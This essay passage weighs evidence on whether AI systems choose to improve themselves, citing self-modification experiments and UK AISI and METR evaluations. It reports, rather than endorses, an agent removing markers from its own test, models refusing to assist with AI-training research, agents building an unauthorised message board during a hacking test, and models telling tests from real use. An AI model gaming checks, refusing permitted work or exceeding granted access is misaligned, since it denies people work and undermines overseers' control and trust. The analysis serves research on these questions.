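The self-improving agents built so far don't settle the disagreement, because people told them to improve and chose how to measure improvement. Researchers gave the Darwin Gödel Machine its coding benchmark, and its agents never had the option of deciding that their scores were good enough. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) observes that human researchers usually write the improvement procedure too. Hyperagents can edit their own procedure, but they still can't choose whether to improve.

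An instructed system can still do something its designers didn't want, as the agent that removed the markers from its own test did. That agent was pursuing the score it had been given, so its behaviour is evidence about badly specified measures. We can infer little from it about whether a system with no such instruction would try to change itself.

Improvement would be self-chosen only if a system that could change itself made a lasting change without any instruction or hint to do so. The change might still serve a task that people had set. In Omohundro's argument, for example, the chess robot improves itself because of the goal it already has.

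### What models do when they have a choice

Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, comes closest to testing this. He gave six models tools to rewrite their own system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. Each model started with an empty prompt and could draft a new version, test it in conversations, adopt it or declare itself finished. In one of three modes, he told the models that they had no assigned goal and could stop immediately. Across 18 runs in that mode, they still wrote 134 prompts.

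How long a system kept making changes depended mostly on the model. In all three modes, both Claude models always declared themselves finished. Claude Opus 4.5 usually did so within three rounds, calling further changes without evidence of a problem "dishonest". GPT-4o stopped on its own in only 11 per cent of runs. When Stroganov extended one of its runs in a mode that asked for improvement, it kept elaborating its prompt for 101 rounds. GPT-4o was the oldest of the six models, so greater capability doesn't seem to explain persistence here.

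The results don't fit either theory neatly. Claude stopped because it found nothing wrong, not to avoid creating a successor with other goals. Honesty, clarity and curiosity kept recurring in the prompts, which is at least compatible with goal protection, but Stroganov measured the content of the prompts, not the models' later behaviour. The changes also affected only a prompt. The experiment gave the models the tools for self-modification and placed them in a loop designed for it, which was a strong hint to change themselves even without an instruction.

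Other tests asked models to help with training that might change them. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), Souly, Kirk and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute had models act as research assistants inside an AI company. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused, sometimes objecting that an AI shouldn't help train itself without human approval.

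The models refused much more often when the research aimed to alter values or reduce self-preservation than when it aimed to improve an ability such as maths. This resembles Omohundro's prediction that systems will welcome new abilities and guard their goals. However, whether the research would change the assistant itself or another model made no overall difference. The refusals therefore seem to reflect a general view of how people should treat AI models more than an attempt by each model to protect its own goals.

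UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* found that such refusals had almost vanished in two later models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. This is some evidence against the plateau Salib expects, because more capable models became more willing to help. However, his prediction requires models to have a say in whether they improve themselves, and models that follow instructions don't have one. The institute also found that every model, when asked, could reliably tell the institute's tests from real use, so the models may behave differently in real use.

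One incident that did not come from an experiment designed to test motives fits Omohundro's argument better. METR later reported that in July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be working separately on a test of hacking skills set up a message board without permission and shared files on it. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, said that the agents also worked hard to get better internet infrastructure, often because it might be generally useful to the group. The agents extended their own tools unasked during an assigned task, but they did not change the models' weights or training.

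No published case from 2025 or 2026 appears to show a model trying, unasked, to improve itself by retraining itself or editing its own weights. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also found no evidence of a related behaviour, models spontaneously trying to copy themselves. This absence is weak evidence about motive, because few deployed models can write to their weights or work long enough to benefit from a change. A better test would give an agent months of varied work and an editable scaffold, never mention self-modification, and record which changes the agent made and whether it avoided those that might alter its goals.
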